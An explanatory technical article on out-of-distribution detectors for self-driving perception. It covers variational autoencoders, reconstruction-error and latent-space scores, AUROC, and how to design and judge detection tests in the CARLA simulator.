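# Out-of-distribution detectors for autonomous driving: variational autoencoders, likelihood regret and generative methods tested on the CARLA simulator

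## What an out-of-distribution detector does in a self-driving car

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that compares the images a self-driving car's software receives with the images used to train that software, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Cars need one because the neural networks that interpret camera images are reliable only on input that resembles their training data. On other input, a network can be badly wrong without its output looking unusual.

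*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) gives the example of an emergency braking system built in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator in which a tester can set the weather, light, town and objects. A perception network (the neural network that interprets the camera images) estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a controller used that distance and the car's speed to set how hard the car braked. CARLA sets rain on a scale from 0 to 100, and the training images covered only 0 to 20. Within that range the distance estimates were off by about half a metre on average, which was accurate enough to stop a car travelling at over 90 km/h a few metres short of a stationary one. In one run the rain rose past 20 after two seconds, the error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the one in front. The rain setting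 changes the camera images but not the car's physical behaviour, so slippery tyres did not cause the crash.

At every step of that run, the network output only a distance, with nothing to show whether it was wrong. Networks that do report a confidence are not much better. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it gave the digits it chose an average probability of 91%. They describe such classifiers as failing "silently". A steering network has the same defect. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) point out that one trained only on highways will still output steering angles on a narrow city street.

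### What counts as out of distribution

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data a model was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A more precise definition treats the training images as random draws from a probability distribution p(x), where x is an image. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) follows the usual definition, that x is OOD if p(x) is low. Nobody knows p(x) for road scenes. Engineers have only a sample from it, so every detector relies on a substitute for p(x), and every test needs someone to decide where the boundary between in-distribution and OOD lies. Cai and Koutsoukos set it at a rain level of 20 because their training data stopped there, although rain at 21 presumably looks much like rain at 19.

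The training data also differs in coverage from the operational design domain, which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions engineers intend the system to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but if only a handful of training images show that sign, the network may never have learned it. An alarm on the Chinese sign means the car is somewhere it should not be driving itself, while an alarm on the rare European sign suggests a gap in the training data.

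Images can be unfamiliar for several reasons, which call for different remedies. In the braking example, the scene contains the usual things, but rain, fog or darkness changes how they look. This is called covariate shift. The distribution of images, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the probability of the right answer y for a given image x, stays the same. For example, a car 30 metres ahead is still 30 metres ahead in fog. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists "distributional shift" and "domain shift" as alternative names.

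A new kind of object poses a different problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no category for dogs. The network cannot classify the dog correctly, however clear the picture, so the car's next action should not depend on getting a better estimate from it. The paper treats familiar objects in unfamiliar form separately, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats for a network trained in summer. It uses "semantic shift" only for these familiar objects, but other researchers also use the term for new ones, so its meaning depends on the paper.

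Faults can also occur in the sensor itself, such as a blurred lens, shifted pixels or electronic noise. Ferreira and colleagues and Hodge and colleagues both classify these faults, along with weather, as covariate shift. That is reasonable for the network, because an ordinary scene produces an abnormal image. But sensor faults and weather require different responses, since a backup camera solves the problem of a blurred lens but doesn't help with fog.

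A single OOD score does not show which of these has happened or how dangerous the situation is. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some OOD images are harmless and that networks also make mistakes on ordinary ones, so they would rather judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions. This is a serious objection to how most of this field measures success, because a detector could separate rain from sunshine perfectly and still be of little use if the perception network works well in rain.

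### Where the detector sits, and its two uses in testing

The detector runs beside the perception network and receives the same camera images. For each image it computes an OOD score, which is higher when the image looks less like the training data. If the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and another part of the system determines the response. In the CARLA set-up of *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), two controllers each compute a steering value, and a decision manager selects one based on the detector's result.

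This kind of detector needs no access to the inside of the driving network, so an engineer can add it to an existing system, or replace the driving network without redesigning the detector. It has to learn what is normal from normal images alone because, as Stocco and Calzana observe, unexpected conditions are by definition unknown at training time. It therefore has no information about which conditions the driving network handles poorly.

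In testing, such a detector can warn of failures during a simulated drive. Stocco and Calzana's tool, SelfOracle, monitors the camera images of a car in the Udacity driving simulator while testers introduce rain, snow or nightfall. They count a collision or a departure from the road as a failure. They do not judge individual steering angles, because the best angle in a new situation is generally unknown and a small error may do no harm. The alarm must come early enough before a failure for a human or a backup system to take over, and it must not sound on drives that go well.

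The other use is to screen test images that a program has generated. Many testing tools alter existing images until a network gets them wrong, and some of the altered images are no longer ones the network could fairly be expected to handle. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked the output of three such tools with a detector trained on the same data as the network under test. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid. Invalid tests take time to generate, and developers then spend more time working out which failures matter. They also inflate neuron coverage, a common measure of thoroughness, which is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates above some level. In one example, valid tests alone reached a coverage of 0.692, and adding invalid tests raised it to 0.808. A team aiming for high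 coverage would therefore have a reason to keep the invalid tests. This approach only partly suits driving, because a tester who generates a snowy street wants it to be unlike the training data.

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used image-generating models to give simulated roads new weather and surroundings, and the models sometimes widened the road or bent a straight road to the left. A car that followed the false bend would be driving correctly, but the test would record a failure. An ordinary OOD score is a poor filter for these errors because it could also reject images for intended changes, such as snow. Instead, the researchers had a second network mark the road pixels in the original and altered images, compared the two outlines, and discarded images in which the road had changed too much.

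### The variational autoencoder

Two of the detectors most often compared on driving images start from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a much smaller description and then rebuilds the input from it. Because the description is too small to hold every pixel, the network has to learn regularities, such as roads narrowing towards the horizon. The hope is that it rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly.

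The first half of a VAE, the encoder, describes an image using latent variables, which are part of the model but are not observed in the data. Cai and Koutsoukos used 1,024 of them. For each latent variable, the encoder gives the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve of plausible values, whereas an ordinary autoencoder gives one fixed value. The VAE draws a random value from each curve and passes these values to the second half, the decoder, which turns them into an image (strictly, a probability distribution over images).

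Training adjusts both halves to make one quantity, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, as large as possible on the training images:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, z is the set of latent values, and q(z|x) is the encoder's set of bell curves for this image. The decoder gives the original image probability p(x|z) given z, and E is the average over values of z drawn from q(z|x). So the first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the latent values. If the decoder's distribution is a bell curve of fixed width around each pixel, this term is the negative squared pixel error, apart from constants.

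The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The prior, p(z), is fixed in advance, usually as a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every latent variable. For one latent variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder outputs the prior itself, the penalty is zero, but the output carries no information about the image. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a penalty of about 2.3. Training therefore favors a more specific output only where it improves reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty, which keeps the encoder from giving every training image its own separate code.

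The name "lower bound" comes from what the ELBO stands in for. One would like to know log p(x), the log of the probability the whole model gives to the image, often called its log likelihood. Computing it means adding up the decoder's answers over every possible z, which is not feasible. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the exact relation:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

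The last term measures how far the encoder's output is from p(z|x), the ideal output for this image given the decoder. It is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log likelihood, and the two are equal only if the encoder's output is ideal. Training brings the encoder's output close to the ideal on average over the training images, but does not ensure that it will be close for a kind of image that was not in the training set.

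### Measuring how well a score works

To test a detector, researchers score images already known to be in-distribution or OOD. Suppose three in-distribution images score 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images score 3, 5 and 6. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly. The true positive rate is the share of OOD images that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution images that do.

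| Alarm if the score is above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 3.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 2.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 1.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, summarizes how well the score separates OOD images from in-distribution ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution one. In the example, eight of the nine such pairs are in the right order (the exception is the OOD image at 3 and the ordinary image at 4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

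Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed AUROC as a standard measure for OOD detection but noted that it fails to account for how rare OOD images are. On a drive of 10,000 images, 10 of them OOD, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would catch 9 of the 10 and raise about 500 false alarms. Its AUROC would be the same if half the images were OOD.

False positive rates from different papers are also comparable only if the papers treat the same class as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats in-distribution images as positive, so its "false positive rate" is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as in-distribution, which are missed detections in the terms above. The AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the scores change sign when the labels are swapped.

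In *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving*, Goyal, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared three detectors on driving camera images, alongside a network that estimates depth. The simplest scores an image by its reconstruction error, the difference between the image and a variational autoencoder's (VAE's) reconstruction of it. Likelihood regret, devised by Xiao and colleagues, also uses a VAE, and scores an image by how much refitting the latent distribution to that image alone raises its evidence lower bound (ELBO). SSD learns image features from unlabelled pictures, without a VAE, and scores a new image by how far its features lie from those of the training set.

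## Designing a detection test in the CARLA simulator

A test of an OOD detector needs some images that clearly resemble the training data and others that clearly do not. On real roads, a researcher has to wait for thick fog or a cow in the road, and by then the street, the traffic and the light have usually changed too. In CARLA, the researcher can produce both kinds of image on demand and change one condition at a time.

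The tester controls the simulator from a separate program, which can add vehicles and other objects and change the weather (CARLA, *Core concepts*). Cloud, rain and puddles each have a setting from 0 to 100, and the position of the sun sets the time of day. Since *release 0.9.13* (2021), the program can also change the surface of any object during a run, for example to cover a stop sign with stickers.

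CARLA also provides the correct answers for each frame, so a tester can compute the perception network's error without labelling anything by hand. Its *Sensors reference* lists a depth camera, which records the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and segmentation cameras, which record the kind of object each pixel shows and can give each object its own number. Chen and Wang (2025) labelled 2,300 images in two minutes this way for their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*.

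Some researchers have instead pasted unfamiliar objects into real recordings. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) explain that in recordings from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, the pasted points differ in intensity from the points around them, so a network may react to the mismatch rather than the object. In CARLA, the object is part of the scene, so the sensors record it like everything else.

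### What to shift

Weather is the easiest thing to change in the simulator. In their braking test, Cai and Koutsoukos changed only the rain, raising it above their training limit of 20. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* reports a wider set of tests. Rain and brightness each ranged from 0 to 50 in training. One test raised rain above that range, another raised brightness, and a third raised both. A fourth kept the weather within range but moved the car to a road that was missing from the training images. This test is important because a detector could pass the other three by responding only to the weather.

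A new town is a bigger change because the buildings, road layout and vegetation all differ, though how much they differ depends on the towns. CARLA's catalogue describes Town 10 as a downtown area with skyscrapers and Town 7 as countryside with narrow roads and barns, and almost any detector should be able to tell them apart. Towns 12 and 13 are harder to distinguish. According to CARLA's *Town 13*, their designers intended one for training and the other for testing, and gave them many common features but different building styles, road textures and plants.

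Chen and Wang used Town 10 as their reference. They extracted the features that an object-detection network's inner layers compute for each image and measured their distance from the centre of the training features. The distance was about 180 to 200 for images from Town 10, 220 to 260 for images from other CARLA towns, and 260 to 280 for unrelated photographs, including pictures of animals. They also added noise to the images from each town in more than 20 steps. As the noise grew, the distance rose and the network's accuracy fell.

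A detector needs that relationship, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Heavy noise affects both numbers, so the curves do not show that distance picks out clean images the network handles badly. It is also unclear which towns were new to the network. Chen and Wang treat Town 10 as the training set in their results, but their methods chapter describes training on images from seven towns. If the network trained on all seven, the experiment measured distance from Town 10 rather than from the training data.

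Taha and colleagues kept the sensors and recording procedure the same and added 11 kinds of object that were not in the training images: a barrel, a mailbox, a construction cone, a container, a clothes container, an advertisement, a hay bale, a shopping bag, a map table, a cardboard box and a newspaper box. Most of each image stays familiar, so a score for the whole image may barely change when the only new object is a shopping bag. The researchers also defined a danger zone in front of the car, which lengthens with speed and turns with the steering. In their test data, 94% of the unfamiliar objects lay outside this zone and were therefore harmless.

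*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) has the design that best isolates a shift, although it tests driving models rather than OOD detectors. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but only one contains the change, such as an animal where a pedestrian would normally cross, or a wall across the lane printed with a picture of a road. Across seven driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. To check that the changed routes were still drivable, the researchers ran a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's own data on all the routes. It succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones.

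Pairing normal and shifted drives would also help in testing a detector. If all the normal images come from one street and all the shifted ones from another, a high AUROC may only mean that the detector can tell the streets apart. With pairs, a tester can count how often the shifted drive scores higher than the normal drive it is paired with. The two drives match only until the car reacts differently, so a frame-by-frame comparison would need the car to follow the same recorded path both times.

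Some of the changes most harmful to driving performance in Fail2Drive would be hard to see in an image. TransFuser++, a driving model that uses a camera and LiDAR, scored 33 out of 100 at ordinary construction sites and 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign, although an image without the sign contains nothing strange. In another scenario, pedestrians walk along the car's lane, and only their behaviour is new. SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, hit them in 87% of cases. A test containing only odd-looking objects and bad weather would therefore overstate how much protection a detector gives.

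### Where to draw the line

In the braking study, nearly identical images just above and below the cut-off of 20 get opposite labels. Giving them the same score is sensible, but it lowers a detector's AUROC. The size of the drop depends on how many test images lie near the cut-off, which is unrelated to the detector's quality.

The boundary between in-distribution and OOD also depends on the training set. A rain level of 40 is OOD in the braking study but in-distribution in the β-VAE study. Even within the β-VAE study, a brightness of 50 is OOD in an opening example, where the network had trained on only two scenes, but falls within the training range in the main experiments.

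A training range can also include values that never appear in the training data. The stated range for rain was 0 to 50, but the eight training scenes used only the values 0, 5, 40 and 50, so no training image showed rain at 20. The test that raises both rain and brightness begins with rain at 50 and brightness at 40. The researchers count this as in-distribution, but no training scene combined heavy rain with high brightness. The scenes with heavy rain had a brightness of at most 10, and the brightest scenes had rain of at most 5. An alarm at the start of that drive would therefore be labeled false, even though it would arguably be correct.

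One way to avoid contradictory labels is to leave out the images near the boundary and test, say, rain of 0 to 20 against rain above 60. This makes the task easier, however, and every detector looks good when the shift is strong enough. Chen and Wang's Town 10 images and unrelated photographs differ so much that their distances do not come close to overlapping. Average image brightness could separate noon from midnight without a network. Reporting the AUROC separately at several levels, such as 25, 40, 60 and 100, is more informative because it shows how strong a shift must be before the detector can detect it.

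### How to split the data

The test also needs normal images that the detector did not train on. Researchers usually set some aside, but this is easy to get wrong with driving data because, as Cai and Koutsoukos note, successive camera frames are not independent. In the β-VAE experiments, the car moved at 0.5 metres per second and the camera took 13 frames per second, so the car advanced about 4 centimetres between frames. If a researcher shuffles frames like these and sets a third aside, nearly every test frame will have a near copy in the training set. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test images reaches the detector during training.

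Leakage between the training and test sets makes a detector look better than it is. The detector has trained on frames nearly identical to the normal test frames, so it gives them low scores. The shifted frames come from other drives, so leakage doesn't lower their scores. This widens the gap between the two groups and raises the AUROC. An engineer who sets the alarm threshold from those low scores will get false alarms on the next ordinary drive.

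Cai and Koutsoukos split their data both ways. For the braking system, they ran fresh simulations with the same random settings to obtain 2,040 normal images. For a second experiment, in which attackers paint lines on the road to mislead a self-driving network, they randomly split 633 images into 506 for training and 127 set aside. Chen and Wang also split their frames at random.

Taha and colleagues recorded a sample every 0.3 seconds, so a car at 5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between samples. They do not say whether their 33,802 training samples and 9,066 validation samples come from separate drives. In their main result, the network's mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, fell from 0.81 on the validation samples to 0.72 on the 6,351 samples with unfamiliar objects. If near copies of training samples had inflated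 the validation score, part of the fall would come from new drives and not from new objects. The network still scored 0.81 on the familiar objects in the second set, which suggests that any such effect was small, although that figure leaves out detections that matched no real object.

Splitting the data by drive instead of by frame solves most of the problem. Whether the drives should also use different roads depends on what the tester counts as OOD. In the β-VAE study a new road counts as OOD, so the normal test images would have to come from new drives on the training roads.

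Similar frames also provide less evidence than the same number of independent frames. The β-VAE test set has 1,300 frames, but they come from five drives of 260 frames each. A detector that handles one of those drives well will get hundreds of nearly identical frames right.

### Which error to record

Ferreira and colleagues object that a monitor should catch wrong predictions and not merely unusual images. A tester can easily address this in CARLA by recording the perception network's error on each frame next to the OOD score and checking whether high scores go with large errors.

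The test should use the error of the network that the detector protects. This is distance error for the braking system, depth error for the network in Goyal and colleagues' comparison, and steering error in the β-VAE study. Chen and Wang used intersection over union (IoU), the area where an object's detected and true outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

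Collisions are a poor measure of perception failure, because perception and driving can fail separately. Gerstenecker and colleagues saw TransFuser++ correctly detect a vehicle blocking the road and still plan to drive on at full speed. When cars were parked at odd angles, it often got the angle wrong but sometimes still steered around them.

Recording the error also reveals shifts that do no harm. When Gerstenecker and colleagues altered the surfaces of stop signs, for example with snow or stickers, three of the four models they examined closely stopped as before. The fourth, SimLingo, went from breaking the stop rule in 6% of scenarios to 33%, because it stopped too far from the line. A detector that flagged every altered sign would score perfectly on OOD detection, although most of the models did not need the warning. Similarly, in the painted-line experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors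 flagged all 105 attacks, but only 69 made the car crash. The other 36 alarms count as successes in the results, though a safety engineer might count them as unnecessary stops.

The size of the error matters as well as how much it changes. Chen and Wang set their cut-off at a distance of about 240 and tested it on noisy images with distances between 235 and 245. Removing the images that their method flagged raised the average IoU from 0.028 to 0.035, a 24.6% increase that they call a significant improvement. However, the network was missing almost everything in these images, including the ones that the detector let through.

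CARLA's rain limits what a test can measure. Cloud, rain and puddles affect only the ordinary colour camera, according to CARLA's reference as quoted in the documentation for Scenic, a language for describing simulated scenes. LiDAR therefore works as well in a CARLA downpour as in sunshine, and a car that switches to LiDAR when the detector raises an alarm will look safer than it would in real rain. The rain also leaves road grip unchanged, so a tester who wants a slippery road has to add CARLA's friction triggers, which change the grip of the wheels within a marked area. The missing loss of grip matters when measuring stopping distances, but not when only checking whether the detector's score rises in rain.

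### A checklist for judging a published test

- Do the normal and shifted images differ in anything besides the intended change, such as the street or the traffic?
- Which values, and which combinations of values, did the training images actually contain?
- Do the researchers report results for weak shifts as well as strong ones, and does their detector beat a trivial score such as average brightness?
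- Do the normal test images come from drives that the detector did not train on, and how many separate drives does the test include?
- How large was the perception network's error on the normal images and on the shifted ones, in absolute terms?
- If the test includes braking or a backup sensor, did the researchers change the road grip and the other sensors' data along with the picture?

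## Scoring images with a variational autoencoder

Reconstruction error is the simplest of the scores that Goyal and colleagues compared. An engineer trains a VAE on images from normal drives and then leaves it unchanged. For each new image, a program subtracts the VAE's rebuilt version from the original, squares each difference and takes the average:

score(x) = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Here n is the number of pixel values (three per pixel in a colour image), xⱼ is one of those values and x̂ⱼ is its rebuilt version. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a rebuilt image that is off by 0.1 everywhere scores 0.01, and one that is off by 0.3 everywhere scores 0.09. Because a VAE draws its latent values at random, the same image can score slightly differently each time. Decoding the mean of each latent distribution removes this variation, and averaging over several draws reduces it.

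The method assumes that an autoencoder trained only on in-distribution images will fail to reconstruct OOD ones. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) states this assumption but notes reports of autoencoders accurately reconstructing several kinds of OOD image. Training does not prevent this, because it lowers the error on in-distribution images without setting a minimum error for others.

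Even so, Hodge and colleagues found many researchers using autoencoder reconstruction to monitor systems at run time. Cai and Koutsoukos built one of their two CARLA rain detectors on a VAE and reported very few false alarms and a delay of under a second. But Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) reimplemented that kind of detector in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* and got mixed results when they drew artificial rain over clean driving images. The AUROC was 0.871 on nuScenes, a set of real city recordings, but below 0.5 on Synthia, a simulated data set where the rainy images tended to score lower than the dry ones. The researchers suspect that white rain stands out more against the darker nuScenes images.

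### Latent size, resolution and error measure

A VAE with as many latent variables as the image has pixel values can copy its input, so every image scores low. With too few, it blurs normal images so badly that they score high. Feng and colleagues tried several sizes on images of 120 by 160 pixels. Detection was best with 1,024 latent variables, about one for every 56 pixel values, and got worse when they added more.

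Choosing a VAE's settings by how well it rebuilds normal images is a mistake, though engineers often do it because it requires no OOD examples. In *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) found that VAEs with more tightly constrained latent variables rebuilt images less well but detected anomalies better. Results also varied with the random seed used for training. They studied rebuilding abnormal images as healthy ones, not driving, but the conflict between reconstruction and detection is likely to be general. It is therefore worth training each candidate more than once and choosing the settings with a few known OOD images, such as foggy ones, that are kept out of the final test.

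Most researchers shrink the images first, which saves computing time and removes fine texture that the VAE would rebuild badly even in familiar scenes. But shrinking also removes detail from small objects. A box 30 pixels wide in an 800 by 600 image is only 6 pixels wide at 160 by 120, which makes it hard to distinguish from a patch of road or a shadow.

The error measure determines how much each difference counts. A pixel off by 0.4 counts 16 times as much as one off by 0.1 under squared error, but only 4 times as much under absolute error. Squared error is therefore better suited to a small, glaring object, while absolute error gives relatively more weight to a faint tint over the whole image. Both compare pixels at the same position, so a sharp edge that the VAE rebuilds one pixel too far left adds almost as much error as a missing one. Fences, leaves and lane markings therefore produce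 large errors even on an ordinary street.

### Why unfamiliar images can score low

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) explains how an autoencoder can rebuild inputs quite unlike its training data. The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which can only add and scale its inputs. Suppose its training data are pairs of equal numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.9). One latent variable is enough to describe them, and the autoencoder learns to replace any pair with the nearest point on the diagonal. The pair (1, 0) comes back as (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.25. The pair (100, 100) is far from all the training data, but it comes back unchanged and scores zero because the score only measures distance from the diagonal.

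With more latent variables, the diagonal becomes a flat surface in many dimensions, and the same argument applies. Networks used on images can bend this surface to follow the data, but most of them use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, the units may stop switching on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear one. Image decoders usually end in a step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, which reduces the problem.

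Even with a very small latent space, an autoencoder can reconstruct some out-of-distribution images better than its training images. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with only two latent variables on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched the latent values for points that the network could decode and re-encode almost perfectly. One such point decoded to a shape that was not a recognisable digit. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47 on the same scale.

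This experiment shows that such images exist, but not that a car will encounter one. The researchers made the image with the decoder itself, which favours a low error, and they used ordinary autoencoders, not VAEs. They also found that whether the problem appeared depended on the random seed, the choice of digits and the stage of training. A detector can pass its tests and still have this problem, which makes the score harder to rely on. The researchers recommend searching for low-error images of this kind before using a detector.

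Real images can cause the same failure. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) describes an autoencoder trained only on handwritten zeros. Some images of other digits had a lower reconstruction error than at least 48% of the new zeros, although a person could immediately tell those digits from zeros.

The evidence is stronger still on road images. Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained ordinary autoencoders on KITTI, a set of recordings from German roads, and tested them on photographs of rooms and Indian roads and on computer-generated driving scenes. The autoencoders reconstructed all of these well. The average AUROC was 0.52 with one network design and 0.35 with another.

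### Fog is easy to rebuild

An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that the score depends on something other than unfamiliarity, and image complexity is a good candidate. The VAE can encode a foggy scene with only a few latent values, but a sunny street with trees, shop signs and parked bicycles needs many more than it has, so the error is high however many such streets were in the training data.

*AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting computer-generated images, measures this effect directly using autoencoders from image-generating models. In real photographs, the reconstruction error rose with the complexity of the image patch and was lowest in areas of a single colour.

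Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with driving images. They measured complexity by local entropy, which is high where neighbouring pixels vary a lot and low where they are alike. Fog lowered it considerably, while rain barely changed it. They then corrected the reconstruction error of any image that was simpler than the training average:

corrected score = reconstruction error × max(1, average training entropy / entropy of this image)

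The average for their nuScenes training images was 5.36. A foggy image with an entropy of 4 would therefore have its score raised by about a third. An image more complex than average keeps its original score. (The paper prints a minimum where this formula has a maximum. That would leave foggy images uncorrected, contrary to the paper's own description.)

The researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images and reported precision, the share of alarms that are correct. For fog on nuScenes, precision rose from 0.634 to 0.788. Since there were equal numbers of foggy and clear images, the false positive rate fell from about 55% to about 26%. For darkened Synthia images, precision rose from 0.542 to 0.706, and the false positive rate fell from about 80% to about 40%. Precision did not improve for fog on Synthia, which the researchers think may be because those images are very bright.

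Adjusting for complexity alone removed about half of the false alarms in two of the three tests of fog or darkness, which supports the explanation. But a detector that raises an alarm on a quarter of normal frames is still unusable without further processing. The correction also treats simple images as suspicious, so an empty motorway under a clear sky may get a higher score for no good reason.

An image's complexity affects its likelihood as well as its reconstruction error. A VAE can assign a high likelihood to simple images unlike any in its training set, and likelihood regret is meant to solve this problem.

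### Small objects disappear in the average

An object 30 pixels wide and 30 high covers 900 of the 480,000 pixels in an 800 by 600 image, or 0.19%. If the VAE fails to reconstruct the object, and its squared error per pixel is ten times that of the background, the average error rises by 9 × 0.19%, or about 1.7%. Ordinary differences between streets can easily change the average by more than that. To double the average error, the object's error per pixel would have to be more than 500 times the background's.

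Scoring smaller patches helps, but resizing the whole image does not, because the object still covers the same share of it. In a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the same object covers 9% of the area and raises the average error by 81%. *Self-supervised quality evaluation of grid maps without ground truth* (2026) uses a VAE in this way, though on maps of which parts of the surroundings are occupied, not on camera images. Scoring patches also creates more chances for a false alarm. An 800 by 600 image contains 48 such patches, and if any one of them can set off the alarm, a single leafy tree may trigger it. Each patch position would need its own baseline for normal error, since the sky is always easier to reconstruct than the roadside.

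### Scoring the latent variables instead

Another approach is to check the latent values themselves. In the example with equal pairs, (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, but its latent value is about a hundred times the usual size. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* therefore adds the Mahalanobis distance between the latent values and their training mean to the reconstruction error. This distance is scaled by how much the training data vary in each direction. The added term catches images far out along the surface, but it can miss those between two groups of normal images, where Bouman and Heskes also found low-error images.

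The most detailed CARLA study of latent scores is *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues. They wanted a detector that also identifies the feature responsible, such as rain or brightness, so that the car can respond suitably. A β-VAE is a VAE that multiplies the KL penalty in the ELBO by a number β. Setting β above 1 increases the penalty for encoding information in the latent variables. Ideally, the network then concentrates its information in a few of them, and each represents a single feature, a property known as disentanglement.

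Their score is the average KL divergence between the encoder's output and the prior over a few chosen latent variables. For each variable, this is the KL penalty used in training without the factor β. The detector does not need the decoder, which saves memory. One weakness is that the score measures distance from the prior, not from the training images. If an image contains none of the patterns that the encoder responds to, the output may stay close to the prior, and the score will be low.

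The researchers used the mutual information gap to choose β and the number of latent variables. For each feature, the gap is the difference between the information carried by the most informative latent variable and by the second most informative, divided by the feature's entropy. The result is averaged over all features. It is 1 if a single variable describes each feature completely and no other variable carries any information about it, and 0 if the top two variables are equally informative for every feature. An automated search found β = 1.4 and 30 latent variables in about 14 hours. A full grid search gave the same values but took more than a week.

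They then selected the variables to score:

1. They grouped three training scenes that differed in rain and three that differed in brightness.
2. For each scene and each latent variable, they computed how much the KL divergence changed from one frame to the next, on average.
3. They compared these averages across the scenes in a group and kept the four variables whose averages varied most.
4. They combined the two lists, which left five variables for the detector.
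5. They used the top variable in each list to identify that feature: variable 2 for rain and variable 25 for brightness.

The second step is questionable. Rain was constant within each scene, so a variable with one steady value in light rain and another in heavy rain would barely change between frames. The procedure would discard it, even though it would be an ideal rain indicator.

While the car drives, a conformal calibration step and a running total turn the scores of the last 20 frames into an alarm. If the detector and the rain variable both cross their thresholds, the system attributes the alarm to rain. If only the detector does, the system attributes it to some other feature. This worked as intended on the test drives described earlier. The rain variable responded when rain rose to 60, the brightness variable when brightness did, and both when both features left their training range.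 On the new road, the detector raised an alarm immediately and neither variable crossed its threshold.

The study summarises detection by the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of OOD images that set off the alarm. F1 is high only if both are high. The researchers also report "minimum sensitivity", the lower of the results for the rain drive and the brightness drive. Three of their nine configurations show where the improvement comes from:

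| β | Latent variables scored | F1 | Minimum sensitivity | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5 selected out of 30 | 97.0% | 96% | 74 ms |
| 1.0 | 5 selected out of 30 | 95.8% | 63% | 75 ms |
| 1.0 | all 30 | 85.9% | 73% | 379 ms |

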